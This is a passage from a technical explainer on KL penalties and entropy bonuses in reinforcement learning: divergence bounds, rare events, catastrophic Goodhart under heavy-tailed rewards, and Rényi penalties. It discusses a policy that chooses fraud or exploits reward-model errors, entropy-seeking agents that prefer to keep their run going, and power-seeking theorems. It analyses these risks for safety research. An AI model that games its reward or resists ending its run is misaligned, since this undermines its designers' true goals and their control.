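A base that imitates people would leave the thermostat and oven at the residents' usual settings, because those settings are independent of how clean the floors are. So the same β can have very different effects with different bases.

For the town, suppose human officials always spend close to 1% on each service. We can model this with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions for shares that sum to 1. With its parameter set to 100 for every service, each share averages 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. The density of the remainder under the Gibbs policy is then proportional to t^9899 (1 − t)^99 exp(−t/β). By our calculation, the average shares are:

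| β | Roads, uniform base | Each other service, uniform base | Roads, human-like base | Each other service, human-like base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0010 | 0.011 | 0.0100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.0091 |
| 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.00001 | 0.90 | 0.0010 |

At β = 0.001, the unscored services keep almost all their money with the human-like base but lose nine tenths of it with the uniform base. At β = 0.00001, the human-like base no longer protects them. Once β is small, each unscored service averages about 100β, so its share still shrinks in proportion to β.

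Language models trained on human text are a base of this kind. Sinha and colleagues note that a uniform reference encourages random exploration, while a pretrained one keeps the policy near behaviour it has already learned. The invariance result implies that the unscored features of an ideally trained model's text look as they do in human text that would earn the same score. For example, a highly rated letter of complaint would have the length, greeting and level of politeness that are ordinary in human complaint letters that would be rated as highly.

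That is reassuring only if humans who reach the policy's scores behave acceptably. Suppose an investment program imitates human fund managers, and its reward is the reported annual return, in percentage points. Suppose also that one fund in a thousand is a fraud, and that honest funds report 5% on average and fraudulent ones 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. Then about one in 1.8 million of the funds that report 10% is a fraud, compared with more than 99% of those that report 30%.

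The optimum chooses fraud 1.2% of the time at β = 10, 13% at β = 5, and 96% at β = 2.5. At any given return, the program is no more likely to cheat than a human manager who reported the same return, and no KL penalty toward this base would change that proportion. The program cheats more often overall because it favors high returns, and most managers in its base who reported high returns were cheating. To reduce fraud, the designer would have to change the base or the reward, or keep β high enough that the program stays among ordinary returns. A learned base could also be wrong about what is normal at returns that few real funds have reported.

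### When the environment is random or the base moves

The proof assumes that the policy can set the probability of each complete option. When chance affects the outcome, the agent controls only its own actions, and runs with equal rewards may not keep their base proportions. The soft Bellman equation guarantees only that actions with the same value Q in a given state keep their base ratio.

Suppose one action always earns 1, while a risky action earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. The base policy chooses each action half the time, so among runs that earn 1, the certain action is twice as common as the risky one. At β = 0.1, the actions have values of 1 and 0.5, and the optimal policy chooses the certain action 99.3% of the time. Among runs that earn 1, the certain action is then about 297 times as common as the risky one. The frequency of any unscored feature that differs between the two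 actions therefore shifts too, even among runs that earn 1.

If each round uses the previous round's policy as its base, the tilt toward high reward builds up, as it did when the chatbot trained twice on the same ratings. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) also notes this buildup. If every round reached its exact optimum, the distribution within each reward level still wouldn't change, but features that move with the reward would keep shifting. After five rounds at β = 0.25, the van's parcels would be 20 standard deviations above their original average, and its hard stops would be 12 above theirs.

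### Trained networks

Best-of-n sampling from a fixed model meets the conditions of the proof exactly because it only selects from the base model's own outputs, whereas training a network does not, because each update changes parameters that affect many outputs at once. Gui and colleagues compared the two on dialogues that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. Best-of-8 sampling won a large share of comparisons with the base model while changing the average response length very little. Training methods had to change length much more to win as often.

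If both had changed only how often each reward level occurred, similar win rates should have come with roughly similar changes in length. The extra drift therefore suggests that training also changed the mix of responses within reward levels, though it isn't proof, because policies with the same win rate can have different distributions of reward. These differences in length didn't show up in the estimated KL divergence. Gui and colleagues note that the divergence is hard to estimate from a limited sample and that very different behaviours can have the same divergence. When they trained a network to imitate best-of-n sampling, its responses won often with much less change in length, so this kind of drift isn't inevitable.

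Evidence about correct answers also points to a gap between trained networks and the optimum. Matrenok and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning made models more accurate on a single attempt, but their advantage over the base model often shrank or reversed when both got many attempts. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the exact optimum is at least as likely as the base model to solve a problem in one attempt, and therefore in any number of independent attempts. A reversal on problems used in training would mean that the network had missed the optimum. On new problems, a reversal could also come from how the training generalized.

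Nicolicioiu and colleagues measured an unscored feature more directly. They had Qwen3-1.7B find paths through graphs where each route passed through a different kind of thing, such as birds or fruits. Every correct path earned the same reward, and the training objective included a KL penalty. Models trained with GRPO used relatively few kinds of route across 64 attempts. Adding a reward for routes that differed from the model's other attempts increased the variety, again by scoring a feature that had been unscored. The paper compares training methods with each other but not with the original model, so it doesn't show how much variety GRPO itself removed.

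In a simple model, training can leave other behaviours almost unchanged. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also let the centres of their two bell curves move, and train them toward a target that includes both behaviours. If the old curve is already correct, the gradient on its centre shrinks exponentially with the squared distance between the curves, so learning a very different behaviour barely moves it. But each centre in their model has its own parameters, whereas in a language model the parameters that make replies more helpful also affect their length and tone. Changing one of these features can therefore change the others, even if they were independent under the base model.

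## How far can a limited KL divergence move an outcome?

The Gibbs formula describes an exact optimum, which a trained network may not reach. A cap on the KL divergence limits any policy that satisfies it, including such a network, whatever the reward and however training went. If a policy p has a KL divergence of at most K nats from the base distribution p0, how far its outcomes can move depends mostly on how quickly extreme outcomes become rare under p0.

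### The square-root bound

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, named after two mathematicians, compares a policy's averages with the base's. For any function h of the options,

E_p[h] ≤ KL(p‖p0) + ln E_p0[ exp(h) ]

E_p[h] is the average of h under p. With h as the reward and β = 1, the inequality restates the earlier result that no policy's penalized score exceeds β ln Z, where Z is the average of exp(h) under the base policy.

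Mroueh uses this inequality to limit how far a reward's average can rise, and the same steps work for any feature g. Let μ be the feature's average under the base, and set h = λ(g − μ), where λ is any positive number:

λ( E_p[g] − μ ) ≤ K + ln E_p0[ exp( λ(g − μ) ) ]

If g is Gaussian under the base with standard deviation σ, the last term equals λ²σ²/2. A feature is sub-Gaussian if some σ keeps the term at or below λ²σ²/2 for every λ, and the argument covers these features too. Dividing by λ gives

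E_p[g] − μ ≤ K/λ + λσ²/2

This holds for every positive λ, so we can choose the one that makes the right side smallest, which is √(2K)/σ. The result is

E_p[g] − μ ≤ σ√(2K)

Applying the same steps to −g shows that the average can fall by at most the same amount. For a Gaussian feature, the average therefore moves by at most √(2K) standard deviations.

With 8 nats, the limit is √16 = 4 standard deviations. The Gibbs policy for a Gaussian feature reaches this limit, so nobody can prove a tighter one without further assumptions. The van program reached it when it averaged 70 parcels a day. Moving twice as far requires four times the KL divergence, so 8 standard deviations would take 32 nats.

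The derivation doesn't use the reward, so the bound also applies to features the reward doesn't score. But a budget of 8 nats allows a large shift of 4 standard deviations. The van could average 26 hard stops a day, compared with the human drivers' 10.

Features that are independent under the base have to share the budget. Applying the inequality to a weighted sum of them shows that their shifts d₁, d₂ and so on, measured in standard deviations, satisfy

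d₁² + d₂² + … ≤ 2K

A KL limit of 8 nats can therefore move one feature by 4 standard deviations or each of 100 features by 0.4. In the second case, no single feature looks unusual, but the sum of the 100 features has a standard deviation of 10 and moves by 40, which is also 4 standard deviations. Moving all 100 features by 4 standard deviations each would take 800 nats.

Correlation weakens this protection. If the 100 features always rose and fell together under the base, 8 nats could move all of them by 4 standard deviations.

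### Rare events

An average can look ordinary while a rare and harmful event becomes common. Suppose human drivers take the van onto the pavement on one day in a million. Let ε be the base probability of such an event and a its probability under the new policy. Sorting all the options into two groups, those with the event and those without it, can't increase the divergence, so

K ≥ a ln( a/ε ) + (1 − a) ln( (1 − a)/(1 − ε) )

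The right side is at least a ln(1/ε) minus the entropy of a choice between two outcomes, which never exceeds ln 2. Rearranging gives

a ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/ε)

For K = 5 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this is 5.69/13.82, or about 41%. Solving the exact inequality also gives 41%, and a policy that raises the event's probability to that level without changing anything else would use the whole budget. Exact solutions for other cases are:

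| Base probability | Highest probability with 1 nat | With 5 nats | With 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 80% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 41% | 76% |
| 1 in a trillion | 4.3% | 20% | 39% |

The bound depends on the logarithm of ε, so making the event a million times rarer under the base only about halves the probability it can reach with 5 nats of divergence. Guaranteeing that a one-in-a-million event stays below one in a thousand would require keeping the divergence under about 0.006 nats, which is far too little for most useful training.

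The ε in the bound is the event's probability under the base model, which can differ from its probability among the people the model imitates. Real drivers might never take the van onto the pavement, but a model trained on limited records of their driving might give it a one-in-a-million chance. A KL divergence of 5 nats can then raise that chance to 41%.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove a related result for base models that use Bayesian reasoning to predict a trusted policy. They show that a KL constraint to such a model is not reliable for controlling an advanced agent. They acknowledge that 2024 systems were too weak to fail in exactly this way, but they fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the result is plausibly relevant in practice.

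### Small costs over long outputs

The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Suppose the base model is equally likely to continue a sentence in either of two ways, and training makes one of them 57% likely. This adds about 0.01 nats of divergence, and a reader would hardly notice the change. Over a response with 1,000 such choices, the divergence is about 10 nats, which is enough to make a kind of response that the base model gives one time in a million the usual one.

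The KL divergence can also be concentrated in a single token. Raising a token's probability from 1% to 100% adds 4.6 nats. That averages less than 0.005 nats per token over a 1,000-token response, even though the token might be the "No" that turns an apology into a refusal.

A cap on the average KL divergence per token therefore allows more total movement in longer outputs. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response can have a total divergence of up to 10 nats, enough to move the mean of a Gaussian feature of the whole response by 4.5 standard deviations. A 10,000-token response can reach 100 nats, enough to move it by 14 standard deviations.

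These bounds also assume that the developer knows the true divergence. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) notes that practical training estimates the divergence from samples and clips the estimate, replacing values beyond some limit with the limit itself. The paper treats clipping as a source of error separate from limited sampling and mistakes in the reward.

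An estimate of KL divergence from sampled replies can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose one reply in 1,000 has a log density ratio of 100, which adds 0.1 nats to the divergence. A sample of 500 replies has a 61% chance of containing no such reply. If the developer clips log ratios at 10, these replies add only 0.01 nats to the estimate even when they appear in the sample at their true rate.

### The divergence of best-of-n sampling

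Best-of-n sampling doesn't use a KL penalty, but it still has a limited divergence. Suppose ties are negligible, and let u be the share of the base's replies that score no higher than a given reply. For a reply drawn from the base, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n replies falls below a given u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n uⁿ⁻¹. This is also the density ratio, and averaging its logarithm gives

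KL = ∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln( n uⁿ⁻¹ ) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n, with u running from 0 to 1

For n = 1,000, the divergence is about 5.9 nats.

Several papers treated this formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n sampling comes to choose the better output almost every time. Its divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

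The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates. Beirami and colleagues prove that it overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the highest probability the base gives to any output. If no output has a probability above one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats.

Under the square-root bound, best-of-1,000 sampling can raise a Gaussian reward by at most 3.44 standard deviations. The actual increase is 3.24, so the method gets nearly as much reward as any policy could with that divergence. Mroueh notes that no algorithm can exceed this limit for a sub-Gaussian reward. The limit applies to the reward the method optimizes and doesn't guarantee any progress toward the designer's true goal.

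Policies with the same KL divergence can carry very different risks. Best-of-1,000 sampling never multiplies a reply's probability by more than 1,000, so a one-in-a-million event rises to at most one in a thousand. Another policy with the same divergence, 5.9 nats, could raise that event's probability to 48%.

### Heavy tails

The square-root bound fails if large values of the feature are too common under the base. Suppose they become rarer only exponentially, as waiting times often do. The average of exp(λ(g − μ)) is then finite only for small λ, and Mroueh gives a weaker bound:

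E_p[g] − μ ≤ σ√(2K) + cK

The constant c is larger when the tail falls more slowly. For an exponential distribution with an average of 1, both σ and c are 1, so the upper bound on the shift at 8 nats is 12 standard deviations. The largest shift any policy can achieve is 10.4 standard deviations, far more than the 4 for a Gaussian feature.

If g is heavy-tailed, meaning that its tail falls more slowly than every exponential, the average of exp(λ(g − μ)) is infinite for every positive λ. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then gives no limit on how far the average of g can move. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, a policy can reach any average reward, however high, with a KL divergence as small as you like.

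The proof constructs the policy from a constant c and a high threshold t. The policy multiplies the probabilities of all rewards above t by one factor, which raises their total to c/t, and the probabilities of all lower rewards by another. The rewards above t then contribute at least c to the average, because each is larger than t and their total probability is c/t.

As an example, suppose a reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. Its average is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87. With c = 10, the construction gives:

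| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding t | New probability | KL divergence in nats | Rise in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 14.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 15.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 15.0 |

In the last row, the average rises by about 17 standard deviations, whereas the square-root bound would have limited the rise to 0.02. Raising t by a factor of 1,000 makes the high rewards 1,000 times larger, so they can occur a thousandth as often and still raise the average by the same amount. The log density ratio rises much more slowly than this probability falls, so the KL divergence falls. If the new probability is 1/t^0.8 instead of 10/t, the average reward grows without limit as t rises, and the divergence still goes to zero.

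The construction also works for language models. A policy can scale the probability of each complete response by a factor that depends only on that response's reward, and the model can reproduce those probabilities one token at a time. The average divergence at any one token is then no larger than the divergence of the whole response.

### Proxy reward without true utility

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the designer's true utility and X is the reward's error. If V is light-tailed, a small divergence can change its average only slightly. If X is heavy-tailed, the proxy is too, and the construction can raise the proxy's average without limit while the average of V goes back to the base's level or lower. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

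In the last row of the table, such a policy would behave like the base in all but one of every 100,000 responses. That one response would score more than a million points because of an error. The average proxy score would look excellent, but users would get almost exactly what the base already gave them.

Raising β doesn't solve the problem, because with a heavy-tailed reward the Z in the Gibbs formula is infinite at every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to keep increasing both reward and divergence than to find the low-divergence policies, and this growth might also raise true utility. But they expect little gain in utility if the developer caps the divergence, because a limited divergence allows only a limited gain in V but an unlimited gain in X.

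The result does not hold for bounded rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the reward is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2, so its average can rise by at most √(K/2), or about 0.012 when K is 0.0003 nats. But bounding the reward can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose designers clip its rewards. Real profits are heavy-tailed, and clipping gives every loss past the limit the same reward, so the agent has no incentive to avoid the larger ones.

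### When the error is light-tailed

In contrast, the paper also proves that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average true utility at the optimum grows without limit as β falls.

Independence makes this easy to see. The Gibbs factor exp((V + X)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so the optimum changes V exactly as it would if the reward had no error. Suppose V and X are independent Gaussians with standard deviations of 1. At β = 0.25, both rise by 4. The policy spends 8 of its 16 nats on useless error, but it still gets the full improvement in utility. (The tails must be light enough for the optimum to exist at every β, as Gaussian tails are.)

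The theorem's formal statement leaves out independence, but the paper's discussion says the result requires it. A proxy that is only right on average isn't enough. In the paper's counterexample, V is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. An optimizer that keeps only responses with a high enough proxy reward ends up with middling utility and large errors, because large errors are by far the most common way to score highly. The paper says the average of V approaches 0 as the threshold rises. By our calculation it approaches 1, because within the middle range a higher V still helps a response reach the threshold. Either way, utility stays bounded as the proxy reward grows indefinitely.

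Keeping only responses above a threshold is also a form of optimization, with no KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that its effect on V also depends on the tails. If the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average of V returns to its base value as the threshold rises. A very high total then almost always comes from one enormous error, so it provides almost no information about V. If the error is independent and its tail falls fast enough, and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit.

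Much therefore depends on whether utility or error has the heavier tail. In the discussion under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of the result, one participant expected utility to be about as heavy-tailed as error. If the two were independent and had the same distribution, then by symmetry half of every gain in the proxy would be a gain in utility. The other participant replied that error won't be independent of utility, so the result depends mostly on how good the outcomes with extremely high error are. The first concluded that without independence "we can predict effectively nothing". This fairly describes what the theorems imply about true utility, but it is too strong for the bounds on divergence, which don't assume independence.

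### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, an open-weight chat model.

The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked roughly Gaussian, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with tails heavier than a Gaussian's. The Llama texts are the more relevant test because a real base model's output resembles them more than it resembles random tokens.

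Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the team also ran a search for sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.2377 and had a log probability of −1339.70 under the Llama model. Consider a policy that produces this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base. Its divergence is approximately

0.01 × ( 1339.70 + ln 0.01 ) = 13.35 nats

The paper prints a minus sign before 1339.70, but its answer of 13.35 nats is right. It gives the gain in average reward as 0.0257, which is correct if the base's average reward is −0.3329. The subtraction as printed gives 0.019. Either gain is tiny for such a large divergence. With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could give only the best 1 in 630,000 of the base's replies.

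This search found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart, but it covered only a small part of the possible sequences, and a stronger search might find something worse. Even if the reward is light-tailed, the error might not be, because heavy tails in the error and the utility could cancel out. Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely.

They are more doubtful that errors are independent of utility. Earlier experiments had found that optimizing a learned reward for too long lowers true performance, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. They think the most likely explanation is that responses with large errors also tend to have low utility. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

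### Penalizing large density ratios more

KL divergence misses the heavy-tail construction because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio, which grows slowly. Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio instead:

D_α(p‖p0) = ln( E_p0[ (p/p0)^α ] ) / (α − 1)

Rényi divergence approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1 and gives large ratios more weight as α rises. At α = 2, the three policies in the table have Rényi divergences of about 9.2, 11.5 and 18.4. The policies with the lowest KL divergence have the highest Rényi divergence.

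Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, turn this into a guarantee. They study rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to a change of scale. A θ of 2 is Gaussian-like, 1 is exponential, and anything below 1 can be heavy-tailed. For any α above 1, they prove that the gain in average reward is at most a constant times

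2^(1/θ) × ( D_α + C )^(1/θ) + 2

where C depends on α and θ. The gain is therefore finite for any finite Rényi divergence. But the bound doesn't shrink to zero when the divergence does, so it rules out unlimited gains without showing that a small budget keeps the reward close to its old level.

For α = 2, a simpler argument gives a bound that does shrink. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of any feature with finite variance moves by at most √(exp(D₂) − 1) standard deviations. When D₂ = 0.5, the bound is 0.81 standard deviations, however heavy the tail. The bound grows exponentially with the divergence, so it is useful only when the divergence is small.

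The paper also covers best-of-n sampling, whose average reward grows at most in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ) when n is large. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. This holds for the proxy reward, which can't grow without limit at a fixed n, but true utility may not improve. If the error is independent of utility and has a much heavier tail, choosing the reply with the highest score mostly selects for error.

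Mixing best-of-n sampling with ordinary sampling can again raise the average reward without limit while the KL divergence stays bounded. Suppose a chatbot uses best-of-n with probability 1/ln n and otherwise samples from the base model. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most 1 nat for every n. If the reward of a base-model reply exceeds x with probability exp(−√x), the average reward rises by about 15 at n = one million and about 29 at n = one trillion. Zhang and colleagues use a similar mixture to show why bounds based on KL fail.

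A cap on Rényi divergence also changes the form of the optimum. Unless the budget is large enough to put all the probability on the best options, the density ratio is proportional to

( r(x) − t )^(1/(α − 1)) if r(x) is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise

At α = 2, the ratio rises linearly with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it would rise exponentially. This slower growth at the top limits extreme rewards. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation, but it only removes options with low rewards, by giving those below the threshold a probability of exactly zero. Other penalties with a finite slope at zero can do the same. A designer who chooses this divergence may therefore give up the interior solution in return for better control of the tail.

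Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight language model, using GRPO with a small reward model as the proxy. They agree that public reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavier by raising each reward's absolute value to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. They used a stronger reward model, kept out of training, as a stand-in for true quality.

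With the KL penalty and the transformed rewards, the proxy generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and then levelled off. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the rewards instead of transforming them produced the same pattern.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tails. The eighth power turns rewards of 2 and 3 into 256 and 6,561, so it also greatly widens the gaps between good replies, much as a far lower β would. The team also kept the penalty's weight at 1 for every order. Rényi divergence never falls as α rises, so a higher order at the same weight penalizes any given policy at least as much, and some of the added stability could come from this stronger penalty.

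In another experiment, the heavy tails came from the reward model itself. The team trained a policy in an artificial setting where it could exploit a known weakness in a public reward model and earn very high scores with meaningless text. Under the KL penalty, the upper tail of the reward distribution grew heavier, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the tail was lighter and the two scores tended to rise together before levelling off. A reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text can therefore produce much more extreme scores once a policy learns to exploit its errors.

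## What new risks does the added randomness bring?

The dangers discussed so far come mostly from optimizing an imperfect reward too hard. Randomness can do harm even when the reward is right, because a policy that gives every option some probability will sometimes pick a bad one.

### Small risks that add up

Suppose the van program must either brake or drive on whenever someone is using a crossing. The reward correctly ranks driving on as worse and scores it 1 point lower. A program that only maximizes reward always brakes. With an entropy bonus at β = 0.1, the probability of driving on is

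e^(−10) / (1 + e^(−10)) ≈ 0.000045

The program drives on instead of braking with probability 0.000045, or about once in 22,000 crossings. Over 10,000 crossings, the chance that it drives on at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000045)^10,000, or about 36%. Compared with always braking, this risk raises its regularized objective by only 0.045 points over all 10,000 crossings.

The risk falls quickly as the reward gap grows. To keep the chance of an accident in N choices below a small number δ, the gap must be at least about β ln(N/δ). Keeping that chance below 1% takes a gap of about 1.38 points for 10,000 crossings and 1.84 for a million. The danger is therefore greatest when the reward for a disaster is correctly lower than the reward for the safe action, but only slightly. With 1,000 such harmful actions instead of one, the program would choose one of them 4.3% of the time.

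A base policy that never drives on removes the risk completely, because the Gibbs formula gives zero probability to any action that has zero probability under the base policy. With a base policy that drives on once in a million crossings, the chance of an accident over 10,000 crossings falls to about one in 2 million.

The risk also depends on how much future reward the agent could lose. Suppose a robot earns 0.1 points for each step it survives, and one of its two actions destroys it. At β = 0.1, it rarely chooses that action while many steps remain, because it would lose all the later rewards. On the last step, it has only 0.1 points to lose and destroys itself 27% of the time. About 37% of long runs end in destruction, and in 95% of those, it happens in the last three steps.

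A developer can train a policy with an entropy bonus and then always take its most probable action. This prevents accidents caused by random draws, but the bonus may still have changed which action is most probable.

### A preference for many continuations

Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors. The left door opens onto a hall with 1,000 exits and the right door onto a corridor with one exit. No path earns any reward, so a reward maximizer is indifferent. An agent that maximizes the entropy of its whole path makes all 1,001 paths equally likely. Since 1,000 of them start with the left door, it chooses that door 1,000 times as often as the right one.

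The soft Bellman equation gives the same answer. With an entropy bonus, the hall is worth β ln 1,000 and the corridor is worth β ln 1, which is 0. At β = 0.1, the agent acts as if entering the hall earned a reward of about 0.69 points. If the corridor gave a real reward of 0.5 points, the agent would still choose the hall 87% of the time.

This happens only if the agent includes the entropy of its later choices in a state's value, as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard maximum-entropy algorithm, does. A method that rewards randomness only in the current choice doesn't create the preference.

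An agent whose objective includes future entropy has an incentive to keep its run going, because it gets no more entropy bonus once the run ends. Suppose it always has ten actions available during the run and discounts the future by 1% per step. At β = 0.1, continuing is worth 0.1 × ln 10 / 0.01, or about 23 points, even if the agent never earns any reward. It would almost always reject an action that gave 20 points but ended the run.

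A KL penalty toward a fixed base policy doesn't create this preference. Suppose the base picks each door half the time and, once in the hall, picks each exit one time in 1,000. The base's probabilities sum to 1 in every state, so with no reward every state has a value of β ln 1 = 0. The optimal policy therefore copies the base and picks each door half the time. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point. If the base is uniform over the available actions, the penalty subtracts the logarithm of the number of actions from the entropy, which cancels the advantage of having more actions.

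This fits the earlier result that an entropy bonus equals a KL penalty toward the uniform distribution. Here, that distribution is uniform over whole paths, so it already gives the left door a probability of 1,000/1,001. A base distribution that is uniform at each choice gives a different distribution over paths, unless every state has the same number of actions and every run has the same length.

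### Agents driven only by entropy

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, remove the reward altogether and let entropy drive behaviour. They imagine a physical force that pushes a system toward states with more varied futures. They define a state's causal path entropy as the entropy of the paths the system might follow from it over a fixed time τ. The force equals the gradient of this entropy multiplied by a strength setting.

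In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, the force pushed a particle to the centre of a box, and it made a cart swing up a hanging pole and balance it. It also led a disc to knock a smaller disc into a narrow tube, which freed a third disc that the first couldn't reach. In a fourth simulation, two discs both pulled on a string to bring an object within reach. They compare the last two results to tool use and social cooperation in animals.

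The model assumes that random jolts from a heat bath move the parts of the system that the force acts on, and that the system stays within a bounded region. The interesting behaviour appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's own dynamics and τ was long enough. The force vanishes if the system and its surroundings are deterministic, if τ shrinks to zero, or if the dynamics are the same everywhere in space. The entropy comes from the jolts, whereas in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning it comes from the agent's own choices.

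Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the force is zero in any discrete-time version where the noise is the same in every state, because every starting point then has the same causal entropy. He adds that the continuous-time version is incomplete because its entropy is relative to a quantity that the original paper doesn't specify.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues study agents that choose their actions to maximize the discounted entropy of their future paths. They model the world as a Markov decision process in which some states offer more actions than others, and a dead agent has only one. In most of their experiments, they calculated the optimal policy from known dynamics.

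One agent lived in four rooms with a food source in each and lost a unit of energy at every step. It earned nothing for eating, but it went straight to food when its energy was low and otherwise roamed through all the rooms. A second agent earned reward for food, with enough random moves added to match the first agent's survival, and spent most of its time near one food source. With a KL penalty toward a uniform base instead of entropy, the optimal agent was a random walker that did nothing to avoid death.

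An agent that values survival can still take risks. In a task where a cart balances a pole, an agent rewarded for staying alive kept the pole nearly upright, while the entropy-seeking agent swung it widely from side to side. A version of the entropy-seeking agent that also valued randomness in the outcomes of its actions spent more time in the half of the track where its controls sometimes failed, and at some settings this considerably shortened its survival.

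### Keeping options open under most rewards

An entropy bonus rewards the agent for having options. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, make a different argument, about rewards with no explicit term for options. They ask which choices an agent would make under most of the rewards its designer might give it.

They use a version of the video game Pac-Man simplified to three outcomes. Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and a maximizer survives in the four where a fruit has the highest utility.

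A Boltzmann chooser, which follows a Gibbs distribution with a uniform base, shows the same tendency. At a temperature of 1, it survives almost every time when death has a utility of 0, 99.3% of the time when that utility is 5, and 0.7% of the time when it is 10. Survival is again more likely than death in four of the six orders. The average chance of survival across all six is exactly two thirds at any temperature, because each outcome gets each utility equally often. Adding randomness to the choice therefore neither causes nor weakens the tendency.

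Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers any finite list of outcomes in which one set contains n copies of another, meaning that swapping outcomes can turn the smaller set into n separate parts of the larger one. For every utility function, at least n times as many rearrangements of its values favour the larger set as the smaller. The theorem holds for Boltzmann choosers, satisficers, utility minimizers, and quantilizers with a uniform base, which sample at random from the best fraction of their options.

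"Most" here refers to a count of rearranged utility functions. It isn't the probability that a real designer's reward favours survival, since designers don't choose rewards by shuffling utilities. The result for Boltzmann choosers also requires an even base. If the base gave death a probability of 98% and each fruit 1%, a chooser with a temperature of 10 would usually die under all six orders.

The agent must also be capable enough that changing its reward changes what it does. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with few rewards. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no reward of the kind they consider can redirect it to the other rooms. They expect better algorithms to be easier to redirect, and so more likely to keep options open. They present this as speculation and say their results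 don't prove anyone will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

### The case for random policies

Randomness can also protect against mistakes in the reward. Suppose the reward overstates the true value of option x by d(x), which is negative where it understates the value. Using d/β as the function in the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives

E_p[ r − d ] ≥ E_p[ r ] − β KL(p‖p0), provided that E_p0[ exp(d/β) ] ≤ 1

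The right side is the penalized objective. Maximizing it therefore maximizes a guaranteed minimum for the true reward under any errors that meet the condition. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove the entropy-bonus version for sequences of decisions. They also show that an adversary who knows the policy can choose errors that reduce the reward to that minimum.

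One example has two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. At β = 1, an agent that always takes the better action is guaranteed an average reward of only 2 − ln 2, about 1.31. The Gibbs policy takes that action 73% of the time, which lowers the average reward to 1.73 if the rewards are correct but raises the guaranteed minimum to 1.62.

The condition allows the reward to overrate an option with base probability q by at most β ln(1/q). At β = 0.1, that is 0.07 points for an option the base picks half the time and 1.4 points for one it picks once in a million. If the reward leaves out a disaster worth −100 points, the error is far above these limits.

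The guarantee for changes in the environment is weaker. To make an agent robust for some positive reward r, the designer must train it on a more pessimistic reward. This reward is the logarithm of r, divided by the number of steps, plus the entropy of the next state. Calculating it usually requires a good model of the environment. The guarantee covers a wider range of changes when the policy has higher entropy.

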